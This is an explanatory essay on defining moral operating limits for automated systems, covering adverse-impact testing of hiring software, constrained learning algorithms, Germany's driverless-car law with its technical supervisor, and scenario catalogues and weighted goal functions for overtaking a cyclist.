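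A ratio below 0.8 is a reason for the bank to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. American law allows an employer to defend a practice that excludes one group more than another by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the helpline needs fluent Polish and fewer men than women speak it, unequal pass rates may be justified. The bank's moral ODD has to specify who investigates and what happens to applicants in the meantime.

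### The four-fifths rule loses its official support

The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to identify adverse impact and defend a test that causes it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, had adopted an unconstitutional reading of that law, including in these guidelines. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders disagreed, arguing that the Supreme Court has for years treated the law's rules on intentional discrimination and on unequal effects as compatible.

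Government agencies have since begun to withdraw the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Labor Department published a rule ending its own version effective 26 October 2026. On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind the interpretive parts of its version, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027, and its version still applied to private employers when it sent the rule.

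The law has not changed. The Civil Rights Act still includes liability for unequal effects, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) notes. The EEOC is unlikely to help them, since its enforcement plan up to 2029 rejects this form of liability, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Eliminates Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines*. A ratio of 0.625 could therefore still matter in a private lawsuit but is now much less likely to prompt a federal investigation.

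Employers may also stop collecting the data. A separate EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping requirements. According to the National Law Review, this and the end of an annual workforce report could together remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data. The annual report gives headcounts by job category, ethnicity and sex. In November the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish it, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), though several states have their own reporting requirements. An employer that stops recording applicants' sex and ethnicity can't calculate the ratio, even if its moral ODD requires it.

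### Guaranteeing an outcome in advance

Monitoring can reveal an unacceptable ratio only after the software has scored real applicants. The probabilistic guarantees that the Delft paper suggests for moral constraints apply earlier, while the vendor is building the model. For these it cites Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), who designed learning algorithms that must satisfy

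Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from the data. The function g measures the undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means the model has broken the constraint. The user chooses g and δ, the highest acceptable probability of the algorithm returning a model that breaks the constraint. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may return such a model for at most 5% of the data sets that could have been drawn. This does not mean that 95% of the model's decisions are fair.

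The algorithm first divides the data in two. It uses one part to choose a promising candidate model and the other part to test it. The test calculates the highest plausible value of g, given the limited data. If that value is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns only the message "no solution found".

For the bank, g could be 0.8 times the men's pass rate minus the women's pass rate, which is above zero whenever the women's rate is less than four-fifths of the men's. (A full version would also cover the reverse case.) The model that passed 48 men and 30 women has an estimated g of 0.384 − 0.30 = 0.084, so it fails. Suppose another candidate model passes 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in the test data. Its ratio is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, and its estimated g is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04. But with so few people the estimate is uncertain. At 95%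 confidence, using a standard approximation, g could be as high as 0.06, so the algorithm does not return this model either. With the same pass rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the upper limit falls to about −0.007, and the algorithm returns the model.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, using entrance exam scores to predict their university grades. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. A second experiment tested predictions of whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the new algorithms reliably enforced all five, and they did so without losing much accuracy, though they needed a reasonable amount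 of data before they returned a model. The researchers present these results as proof of principle and say the framework cannot prevent bad behaviour the user never thought of.

The user still has to decide what counts as unfair. In another example, about predicting job applicants' ability from their résumés, Thomas and colleagues accept that one group may get higher scores on average, because its members may do better work, but they object if the software overrates one group and underrates the other. By that standard, pass rates of 48% and 30% could be acceptable, even though they fail the four-fifths rule. The standard depends on an unbiased measure of performance. In the Delft scenario that measure is the annual evaluation, and if managers underrate women, a model that copies their judgements exactly will appear to make no errors.

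The guarantee also assumes that the people in the data resemble the people the model will score. The Delft scenario violates this assumption because its data come from current employees, whom the employer has already selected, rather than applicants. The employer can also change the passing score at any time. A model that satisfies the constraint with a passing score of 65 may violate it at 75, so the bank would have to add the passing score to its domain and repeat the test whenever that score changed.

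## Germany's driverless-car law: an approved operating area with ethical conditions

Germany already has a law that combines an operating domain with ethical conditions. It allows driverless cars on public roads, but only in areas an authority has approved. It also regulates what a car may do when it can't avoid causing harm, or when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

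Many of the ethical conditions come from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed on 20 rules. Rule 2 allows the state to license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 5, engineers should prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting cars to traffic environments they can control. A car that never drives down streets where children play between parked cars will seldom have to choose between hitting a child and hitting an oncoming cyclist.

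Rules 7 to 9 apply when prevention has failed. Under Rule 7, human life has priority, and the car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

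The Commission's report considers one argument for how a car could reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another, which is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Suppose a car can either carry on into five people or swerve into one. If each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, a policy of swerving cuts everyone's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so all six have a reason to accept it beforehand. However, the report later rejects sacrificing one person to save several, and the members disagreed about cases in which the car already threatens everyone involved. The argument also works only if the risks are equal, and someone who usually walks alone would be the one the car swerves into more often than someone who usually walks in a group.

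According to Rule 8, a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between two lives, depends too much on the specific situation to be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. The Commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but that a court may decide afterwards, knowing the circumstances, that the driver was not culpable. A programmer would have to make that judgement in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The Commission therefore recommends that an independent public agency collect the lessons of real accidents.

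### Who approves the operating area

In July 2021, an Act on autonomous driving added sections 1d to 1l to Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). The official text now includes amendments from May 2026. The details are in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022). The government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021) places the vehicles it covers at Level 4 automation and mentions shuttles for employees, deliveries of post, and trips between medical centres and care homes.

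The Act defines an *operating area* as a specific part of the public road network. This definition covers less than an ODD because it includes no limits on weather, light or speed. Those limits are part of the vehicle's approval, which requires the manufacturer to identify and assess the dangerous scenarios in the vehicle's ODD.

Suppose a bus company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The manufacturer first needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, unless the vehicle has an EU type approval or something comparable. The bus company then chooses the operating area and submits a digital map of it, with the purpose and conditions of operation. The authority responsible under state law approves the area, or, for roads under federal management, the company that runs them. The area is suitable if:

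- the shuttle can handle all the driving there by itself
- the roads meet the shuttle's technical requirements
- the shuttle neither impairs the safety and flow of traffic nor endangers people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does
- no other public interest, such as protection from noise and pollution, stands in the way.

The last condition could cover residents' objections to heavy driverless traffic on a quiet street. The authority has to consult the municipality but not the residents. It can attach requirements to its approval, such as an initial ban on carrying passengers.

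If the shuttle reaches the edge of its area, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Under the Act, this means stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, with due regard for traffic conditions and the safety of road users and third parties. If the company uses the autonomous function outside the area, the authority must revoke its approval.

A 2021 Deutscher Bundestag document records the objection that the bill did not make clear which state authority would approve operating areas. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the industry association Bitkom, still calls for clearer responsibilities, simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks. The Bundestag's research service reported in 2026 that manufacturers could so far use EU type approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

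The Federal Motor Transport Authority can also issue test permits, which require a supervisor to be present and watch the vehicle constantly. It may waive the requirements of section 1e, including the ethical conditions, for these tests, so a self-driving car on a German street is not necessarily subject to them.

### When the car cannot avoid harm

Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is and put human life first. If the car cannot avoid endangering human lives, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These conditions closely follow Rules 7 and 9.

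The ordinance adds that the car may not rank the lives of other road users or bystanders below those of its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The rule is weaker than the Commission's version, which prohibited the people who create the risk from sacrificing uninvolved people. The ordinance allows a car to give equal weight to its passenger and a pedestrian, even though only the passenger chose to travel by car.

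To meet these conditions, the car has to recognise people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks and choose a suitable manoeuvre. Under the ordinance, when the car predicts movement, it should assume that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) could then stop in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 10), or just under 10 metres. The ordinance has no comparable figure for weighing risks to different people. It does not specify, for instance, how large a risk of a broken leg the car may impose on a passenger to spare a cyclist a small risk of death.

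### A van in the lane

Most conflicts on the road are less dramatic. Suppose a delivery van is blocking the hospital shuttle's lane, and the shuttle has no room to pass without crossing the solid line that separates the lane from oncoming traffic. Vehicles may not cross a solid line.

1. *The shuttle stops.* It must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it could continue only by violating traffic law. It may not cross the line on its own initiative, even if the road ahead is empty.
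2. *It proposes a way to continue.* It might suggest crossing the line for 20 metres at walking pace, and it has to send the human supervisor enough data to judge the situation, such as camera images and the distance to oncoming vehicles.
3. *The supervisor decides.* The Act calls this person the *technical supervisor*. If the data are good enough to assess the manoeuvre and it would not endanger traffic safety, the supervisor must release it. If a bend hides the oncoming traffic, these conditions are not met and the shuttle stays where it is.
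4. *The shuttle drives around the van.* The supervisor does not steer. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself and must still avoid collisions, so it has to brake if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van.
5. *The company keeps a record.* It has to store when the supervisor released the manoeuvre, along with data such as the shuttle's position and speed.

If the line had been broken, the shuttle could have overtaken the van without approval, since under the ordinance it should be able to change lanes safely around stopped vehicles. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when the shuttle can't cope for other reasons. The shuttle has to check this instruction and reject it if it would endanger people. For example, if the supervisor told it to use a pavement with pedestrians on it, it would have to remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. The supervisor and the shuttle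 can therefore each stop the other, and as long as the shuttle's checks work, the supervisor can't make it do something dangerous.

Section 1e does not specify how long the shuttle should wait before concluding that it can continue only by breaking a rule. If the van's driver is only delivering a parcel, the shuttle could continue lawfully after waiting two minutes. The section also does not list the rules from which a supervisor may release a vehicle, so the same test of traffic safety applies to a solid line, a one-way street and a broken traffic light. Sections 1d to 1l do not expressly state that the supervisor's release makes the crossing lawful, although the procedure would make little sense otherwise.

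Stopping for every van could take up a lot of staff time. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If a company had 100 shuttles and each met five blocked lanes a day, at two minutes per case the supervisors would spend nearly 17 hours a day on these stops. If a stationary shuttle is endangering or obstructing traffic, the company must remove it from the road at once, and the stop is investigated afterward.

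The supervisors don't have to watch the vehicles continuously, and they may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The supervisors themselves need a technical qualification, such as a degree in mechanical engineering, as well as the manufacturer's training and a driving licence. They must contact the passengers immediately when a vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition, and deactivate the autonomous function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

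### Limits on place and limits on conduct

The approval of the operating area covers both questions in a moral ODD: whether the shuttle can handle the route, which is a technical matter, and whether it ought to be there, which involves local risk and other public interests. As with an ordinary ODD, however, the resulting boundary does not include the reasons for it, which stay in the authority's files.

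Most of the ethical conditions limit how the car drives, not where, and they apply throughout every approved area. The priority of human life, the ban on weighing personal characteristics and the Mercedes rule do not exclude any street. A school need not affect the boundary either, because the ordinance requires the car to adapt its speed near schools but does not ban it from driving there. The law avoids some of the confusion in the Delft paper by separating place from conduct.

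The blocked lane is the closest the Act comes to an exit from a moral domain. Two norms conflict, because the shuttle should obey the line but also get its passengers to hospital, so it stops and a human decides. George and colleagues wanted control and responsibility to pass to humans at such a point, but here only the decision does, and the vehicle still does the steering. This supports tracing well, because a trained person has to approve the manoeuvre and the authorities can obtain that person's name.

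This provision does less for tracking. The shuttle requests help when it detects a conflict with traffic law, which is much easier to detect than a moral problem. Traffic law is a convenient substitute for moral reasons because legislators have already turned many of them into signs and lines, but the two don't always match. If the shuttle can lawfully overtake a slow funeral procession, the provision doesn't require it to stop and request help. Yet it must request help to cross a solid line on an empty road, where few people would see a moral difficulty.

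### Who decides about numbers

The Act includes the Commission's ban on considering personal characteristics but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another. It also doesn't require a car to save the larger number of people. A manufacturer could program a car to swerve away from five people towards one, or to stay in its lane, and defend either choice under the general duty to reduce harm.

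The main legal objection to this gap is that private companies should not make life-and-death decisions. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life as well as not to take it. A state that requires cars to save the larger group shares responsibility for the death of the smaller one, while a state that forbids this lets more people die. Even if the state leaves the question open, software will still make the choice. On this view, minimising harm could be compatible with the Convention, and a law for software needs to be more exact than a law for human drivers. Surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment, which collected answers from more than two million people online, found strong support for saving more lives.

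Defenders of the gap can appeal to the German constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft with innocent passengers on board to save people on the ground, because this would treat the passengers as mere means. Most German legal scholars conclude that the law may not offset one person's life against another's. Popular support in a survey wouldn't change that. Critics reply that shooting down an aircraft deliberately causes the almost certain death of its passengers, while a car chooses between uncertain risks.

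This uncertainty also makes an exact rule hard to apply. Suppose that braking in a straight line gives each of five people a 10% risk of death, while swerving gives one person a 60% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 (5 × 0.10) for braking and 0.6 for swerving, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would require braking. If the true risk to each of the five is 13%, the expected number of deaths from braking rises to 0.65, and the same rule would require swerving. An error of three percentage points in a split-second estimate would therefore reverse the decision. The EU's 2022 rules for approving driverless vehicles do not settle the matter either. They prohibit weighting by personal characteristics and require cars to minimise risks to everyone, but do not mention numbers of victims.

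The difficulty of estimating risks is a good reason to leave a precise formula for comparing them out of the Act, but a weaker reason to let each manufacturer choose one in private. German authorities can already demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, so they could find out how a car compares risks to different people. In Rule 12, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving went further and called for public guidance on how to program automated vehicles, reviewed by an independent body.

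## Overtaking a cyclist: ethical conditions in scenario catalogues

Under German law, a driverless shuttle has to ask for help when it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. If it catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, it can continue lawfully at the cyclist's speed, so the procedure for the delivery van does not apply. It could follow the cyclist for ten kilometres with a queue of cars behind it. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether it should, and they can record the decision in a *scenario catalogue*, an organised collection of situations for specifying and testing how a vehicle behaves.

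### From a sentence to a test

An ODD lists conditions, while a scenario describes what happens in them over time. "Two-lane road, wet, daylight" could be part of an ODD. "A car catches up with a cyclist, waits behind her for 20 seconds and then passes" is a scenario, and it could take place inside one vehicle's ODD and outside another's. Engineers usually describe scenarios at three levels of detail:

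- A *functional* scenario is a description in words, like the one above.
- A *logical* scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, such as 30 to 60 km/h for the car, 10 to 25 km/h for the cyclist and 2.75 to 3.5 metres for the width of the lane.
- A *concrete* scenario has one value for each parameter, for example 50 km/h, 25 km/h and 3 metres. Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a test track.

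Many of the parameters come from ISO's classification of operating conditions, which covers some things that matter morally, such as school areas, lighting, and *vulnerable road users* (cyclists and pedestrians). The classification has no attribute for a person's discomfort, so an ODD written with it cannot exclude situations in which a cyclist feels threatened. A catalogue entry can, however, mention the cyclist's discomfort as an effect of what the car does.

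### What experts would have the car do

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, psychology, ethics and law.

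The researchers first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Ten of these were safety, traffic law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, the environment, local customs, courteous driving, communication with other road users, and public acceptance. The other three concerned watching the road and handing over control.

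The experts then watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting that is 20 minutes away at the current speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane. The car approaches a cyclist travelling at half its speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

Suryana and colleagues asked experts what would happen next, and some also said what should happen. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated driving, said that it should stay behind. Several thought it should overtake, even across the lines. They argued that a slow car disrupts traffic, frustrates its passenger and increases emissions, and that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them. Five experts described the person in the car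 taking control and overtaking manually.

The researchers derived an order of priority from these answers. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default, but the car may depart from it within careful limits if safety is fully maintained and strict compliance would reduce efficiency or comfort, or harm the environment.

The evidence for this order is thin. Later in the interview, the researchers asked the experts to rank the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but they left those answers for future work. They inferred the order from how the experts talked about each reason. They also report that experts who gave several reasons for overtaking presented them as equally important.

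People who agree to put safety first may still disagree about what the car should do. One expert considered it safer to stay behind because overtaking is risky, while another considered it safer to overtake because a slow car disrupts traffic. The answer depends partly on how far ahead the road is clear. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25 km/h, and the car has to gain 36 metres on her to pass with a reasonable gap before and after. This takes 5.2 seconds, in which the car covers 72 metres. An oncoming car at 80 km/h covers another 115 metres, so the manoeuvre needs nearly 190 metres of clear road. The written description of the video does not include the length of clear road. But staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger by 72 seconds per kilometre.

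### Ordinary driving and emergencies

People may also weigh the same reasons differently when lives are at stake. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find out which attributes of a situation should count. They adapted their initial list from medical ethics, which deals with similar choices when treatment is scarce. The list included controversial attributes such as social status and *fair innings*, the idea that everyone should have an equal chance to live a certain number of years.

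The researchers recruited 100 people on a university campus and paid them €10 each. They chose 11 features to vary, such as a pedestrian's profession or a delay to the journey, and for each wrote a critical scenario, in which serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one, in which it was not. In one critical scenario, an empty car with failed brakes was heading for a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. After each scenario, participants scored the relevance of ten attributes from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), explained their scores and could add attributes of their own.

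| Attribute | Mean score, critical | Mean score, non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Protecting the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |

Gros and colleagues treat the first four differences as significant and conclude that these attributes may need different weights in different situations. In ordinary driving, participants considered the law more relevant than arrival time. They might therefore be less willing than the Delft experts to let a car cross a double line for the sake of a meeting, although the two groups answered different questions.

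We can learn little about the cyclist from the scores for psychological harm. Participants explained that they were mainly thinking of the family a victim would leave behind, not of somebody frightened by a passing car. Participants also split 51 to 49 on whether the list of attributes was complete. The researchers added energy efficiency and environmental harm (damage to nature, animals and property) based on their suggestions.

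If weights depend on how critical a situation is, a catalogue has to define "critical". The researchers deliberately let participants interpret the word, so the study provides no threshold. Overtaking a cyclist is usually uneventful, but it can become critical within a second if the cyclist swerves around a pothole.

### A lawful pass that frightens the cyclist

The interviews by Suryana and colleagues also included three possible manoeuvres. Staying behind suits the cyclist and is legal, but makes the passenger late. Squeezing past within the lane suits the passenger and is legal, but frightens the cyclist. Crossing the lines suits both but breaks the law. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) call a situation like this, where every option compromises some relevant value, a *value conflict*. They propose that developers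 search for these conflicts during design and use them to find out what people care about, because abstract interviews and ready-made lists of values may miss it.

Their procedure has five steps. The version below applies it to their example of a cyclist who feels intimidated by a lawful pass. The distances are invented.

1. *Provisional values.* Developers start with rough, cautious assumptions about what people want. They might assume that cyclists want 2 metres of room, although the law in this example requires only 1.5.
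2. *Interaction model.* They describe the car and the cyclist in terms of goals, beliefs and possible actions. The car has the goal of arriving on time, can follow or pass, and treats every lawful pass as comfortable. The cyclist has the goal of riding without fear.
3. *Conflict scenarios.* A program searches the situations that can arise in the model for those in which the goals clash. It finds passes at between 1.5 and 2 metres, which are lawful but may be intimidating.
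4. *Stakeholder review.* Cyclists watch simulations of these passes in different light and on different road surfaces. They might accept 1.6 metres on a dry road but object to the same pass through standing water because the spray would soak them.
5. *Refinement.* The developers add splash water to the model and correct their assumptions about distance. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model sufficiently reflects what people expect.

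The program in step 3 can only combine attributes that are already in the model, so a person had to identify splash water. It is a new attribute that depends on how much water is on the road, how fast the car is going and how close it passes. Engineers already list lighting in ODDs, but the review gives it a second purpose, which may need a stricter limit. A car with good sensors may be well within its technical ODD on an unlit road where a close pass would terrify a cyclist.

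The developers now know about a conflict that the car cannot detect. Rakow and colleagues suggest changing any of the three parts of the model. Better sensors could correct the car's beliefs by helping it recognise signs of discomfort. The developers could instead disable close passes or give punctuality a lower priority. Disabling close passes seems the most reliable, since it does not require the car to infer a cyclist's feelings from behind.

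The search for missing attributes continues after release, when people can report behaviour they dislike. Suppose a cyclist complains about a car that passed her at 1.6 metres and 40 km/h. If the car recorded only distance and speed, her case looks the same as hundreds of passes that bothered nobody. The developers would have to start recording light and water, and might never be able to explain the first complaint.

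Rakow and colleagues describe the procedure but do not report a trial, so splash water is their own example of what cyclists might mention. They use the resulting values to write value-aligned ODDs, which the next section covers, and propose using the conflict scenarios as test cases.

### One catalogue entry

The entry below shows how the results could look in a catalogue. Its figures are invented, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

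| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A car catches up with one cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line |
| Speeds | Car 30 to 60 km/h, cyclist 10 to 25 km/h |
| Road | Lanes 2.75 to 3.5 m wide, with 0 to 400 m of clear road in view |
| Surface | Dry, wet, standing water |
| Light | Daylight, street lighting, dark |
| People affected | Cyclist, passenger, drivers behind, oncoming drivers |
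| Reasons to wait | Risk of a head-on crash, traffic law, the cyclist's fear of a close pass |
| Reasons to pass | The passenger's punctuality, delay to drivers behind, the cyclist's unease at being followed |
| Acceptable while waiting | Staying at least 15 m behind, and pulling into the next lay-by if five vehicles are queuing |
| Acceptable when passing | Crossing the line only if the law allows it, with 200 m of clear road and 1.5 m of room for the cyclist, or 2.5 m in the dark or in standing water |
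| Never acceptable | Squeezing past within the lane, or closing up to hurry the cyclist |

In a lane 3 metres wide, the car has to cross the line to pass considerately. If the cyclist rides half a metre from the edge and takes up 0.6 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide can leave a gap of only 10 centimetres while staying in the lane. Leaving 1.5 metres would put the car 1.4 metres into the opposite lane. The entry gives the law priority, so the car waits and the passenger may be late, though the experts who wanted the car to overtake would have written the entry differently.

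Because the entry records the reasons for its limits, it is easier to revise than an ordinary ODD. One expert said that British law allows drivers to cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. A company moving its cars to Britain would know that it could relax the rule about the line for slow cyclists but should keep the limits that protect cyclists from fear and spray.

Engineers use the entry to test the car, not to control it. They pick values from the ranges, run the resulting concrete scenarios, and check whether the car behaved acceptably. They can measure the gap to the cyclist directly, but they must still define "closing up to hurry the cyclist" in metres and seconds.

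### A million combinations

The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly. With ten attributes that have four possible values each, the number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Adding splash water as an eleventh attribute with four values raises it to 4,194,304.

At a minute per scenario, a thousand simulators running in parallel could get through all 1,048,576 scenarios in about 17 and a half hours. Having people judge the results is much harder. One person spending 30 seconds on each scenario would need more than 8,700 hours. The developers can automate the judgement once they have agreed on figures such as the 2.5 metres, but the program then applies their existing reasons and cannot identify new ones.

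Engineers often reduce the number of scenarios by *combinatorial testing*, which selects them so that, for example, every pair of values occurs together at least once. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs, and each scenario contains 45 of them, so a few dozen scenarios can be enough. However, the cyclist's fear might arise only when the road is dark and has standing water on it, and the car is fast and close. Thirty scenarios can contain at most 12% of the combinations of four values, so they could easily miss this one.

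*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) also objects that test cases should occur in the same proportions as in real use, which combinatorial selection does not ensure. Software that recognises objects will always make some mistakes, so a test has to estimate how often they occur, and the estimate depends on the mix of cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are reversed.

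This is good advice for measuring an error rate, but an average can hide an ethical problem. If only one pass in a thousand happens in the dark with standing water, a car could frighten the cyclist on every such pass and still behave acceptably in 99.9% of all passes. People who cycle to work before dawn in winter would experience much more than their share of the failures. A catalogue of ethical conditions should therefore report results separately for these conditions.

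### Whose reasons go in

The reasons in the catalogue depend on whom developers consult. Suryana and colleagues found their first participants through their professional networks and others through referrals. They suggest including regulators, insurers and urban planners in future. Some of the experts may cycle, especially in the Netherlands, but the researchers did not select anyone to speak for cyclists.

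All 100 participants in the study by Gros and colleagues were between 18 and 34. This matters particularly for fair innings, which favours the young. Participants gave it a score of 3.08 in critical scenarios, but older people might have objected to it. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may be biased, and they draw no conclusions about which attributes to keep, leaving that decision to legislators.

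Rakow and colleagues' procedure involves stakeholders directly, but it has no rule for choosing them or for resolving disagreement. A confident cyclist may be happy with 1.5 metres of clearance, while a parent with a child on the back of the bike wants 3. Developers could use the average, use the distance the most anxious cyclist wants, or let a public authority decide.

### A formula set by public bodies

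Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, doubt that any list of rules or situations can be complete. They examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Some respondents ruled out speeding, while others would allow it briefly, for instance to finish overtaking. A majority would let a car mount the pavement to avoid a collision, but only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. People disagreed about these two fairly simple rules, and nobody could list all the circumstances in which an exception would be right.

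More training data would not solve the problem, according to Reed and colleagues, because no data set covers every situation and examples of driving do not contain the values behind it. They propose an *ethical goal function*, a formula that scores the possible actions so that the car can choose the best one. The simplest form, which Gros and colleagues write out, is a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

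Here x is a state of the world, such as the result of overtaking, and Aᵢ is one of its attributes, such as harm to a person. The function uᵢ converts the attribute into a score, and wᵢ is its weight. The following invented figures compare two options for the cyclist, assuming both are equally safe.

| Attribute | Weight | Follow | Cross the line and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
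| Cyclist's comfort | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Legality | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Punctuality | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.815 | 0.755 |

With these weights the car follows the cyclist. If legality had a weight of 0.1 and comfort 0.3, the totals would be 0.775 for following and 0.845 for passing, so the car would pass. Standing water might then reduce the comfort score for passing from 0.9 to 0.3. The total for passing would fall to 0.665, and the car would follow again.

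The formula's main advantage over a catalogue is that nobody had to write an entry for this combination of circumstances. But it gives the right answer only if somebody has included splash water in the comfort score. Developers would still need a procedure like the five-step one to discover that splash water matters, and a set of scenarios to check the formula's results.

A weighted sum also conflicts with the experts' view that safety is non-negotiable. In the table, arriving punctually adds 0.08 to the total for passing, enough to offset a drop in its safety score from 0.95 to 0.79. To prevent this, the formula would need a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of punctuality.

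Reed and colleagues want public bodies to set the weights, since manufacturers have no democratic mandate. An international body such as the United Nations forum on road traffic safety would define the framework. National authorities would then choose the values after public deliberation and tests in simulation, and an elected minister would answer for them. Cars would switch to the local function when they crossed a border. Owners could not alter the function, but the authorities would revise it as they saw how the cars behaved. This is a much better answer to the question of who decides than a catalogue written inside one company, although it would be hard to hold a meaningful public debate about whether legality should have a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

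The proposal also leaves open when the function should apply. Reed and colleagues warn against reserving it for emergencies, because nobody can specify in advance what counts as one. Yet later results from Gros and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 proposal, suggest using different weights in critical situations, which would require specifying in advance what counts as critical.

A goal function ranks whatever options the car has and returns the best one, even if all of them are bad. Unlike an ODD, it has no boundary outside which the car may not act. An authority could add a minimum total, below which the car would have to stop or hand over to a human, but this would bring back a boundary that somebody has to define.

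## A highway domain with entry and exit conditions, and how a vehicle detects them

A car that can trade one goal against another needs limits on which goals it may trade, and when. In the short vision paper *Brake or Drive*, Rakow and Schwammberger (2023) propose such limits, which they call "moral operational domains". These would define which moral decisions an automated vehicle may make in which situations, and when it must make them.

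The Delft proposal mainly concerns where a system ought to operate. Rakow and Schwammberger's proposal limits which decisions the car may make by itself, so the car can keep driving when it reaches the limit. On a given road, it might be free to choose between saving fuel and arriving earlier, but not to decide whether to drive onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass.

The car has such choices because traffic law leaves many driving decisions open. A speed limit sets a maximum but doesn't determine how fast to drive below it. Rakow and Schwammberger count trading fuel for time as a moral decision. They would let several parties supply the moral rules, with the legislature's rules taking priority over the manufacturer's. Owners could add preferences such as saving fuel. The car might learn low-priority preferences from examples, but the most important rules should come from public debate.

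The car must make some decisions itself. If a road suddenly floods or a lorry is about to lose its load, there may be no time to involve the driver, and a car without moral guidance would probably behave badly. The Delft proposal has no equivalent duty to decide.

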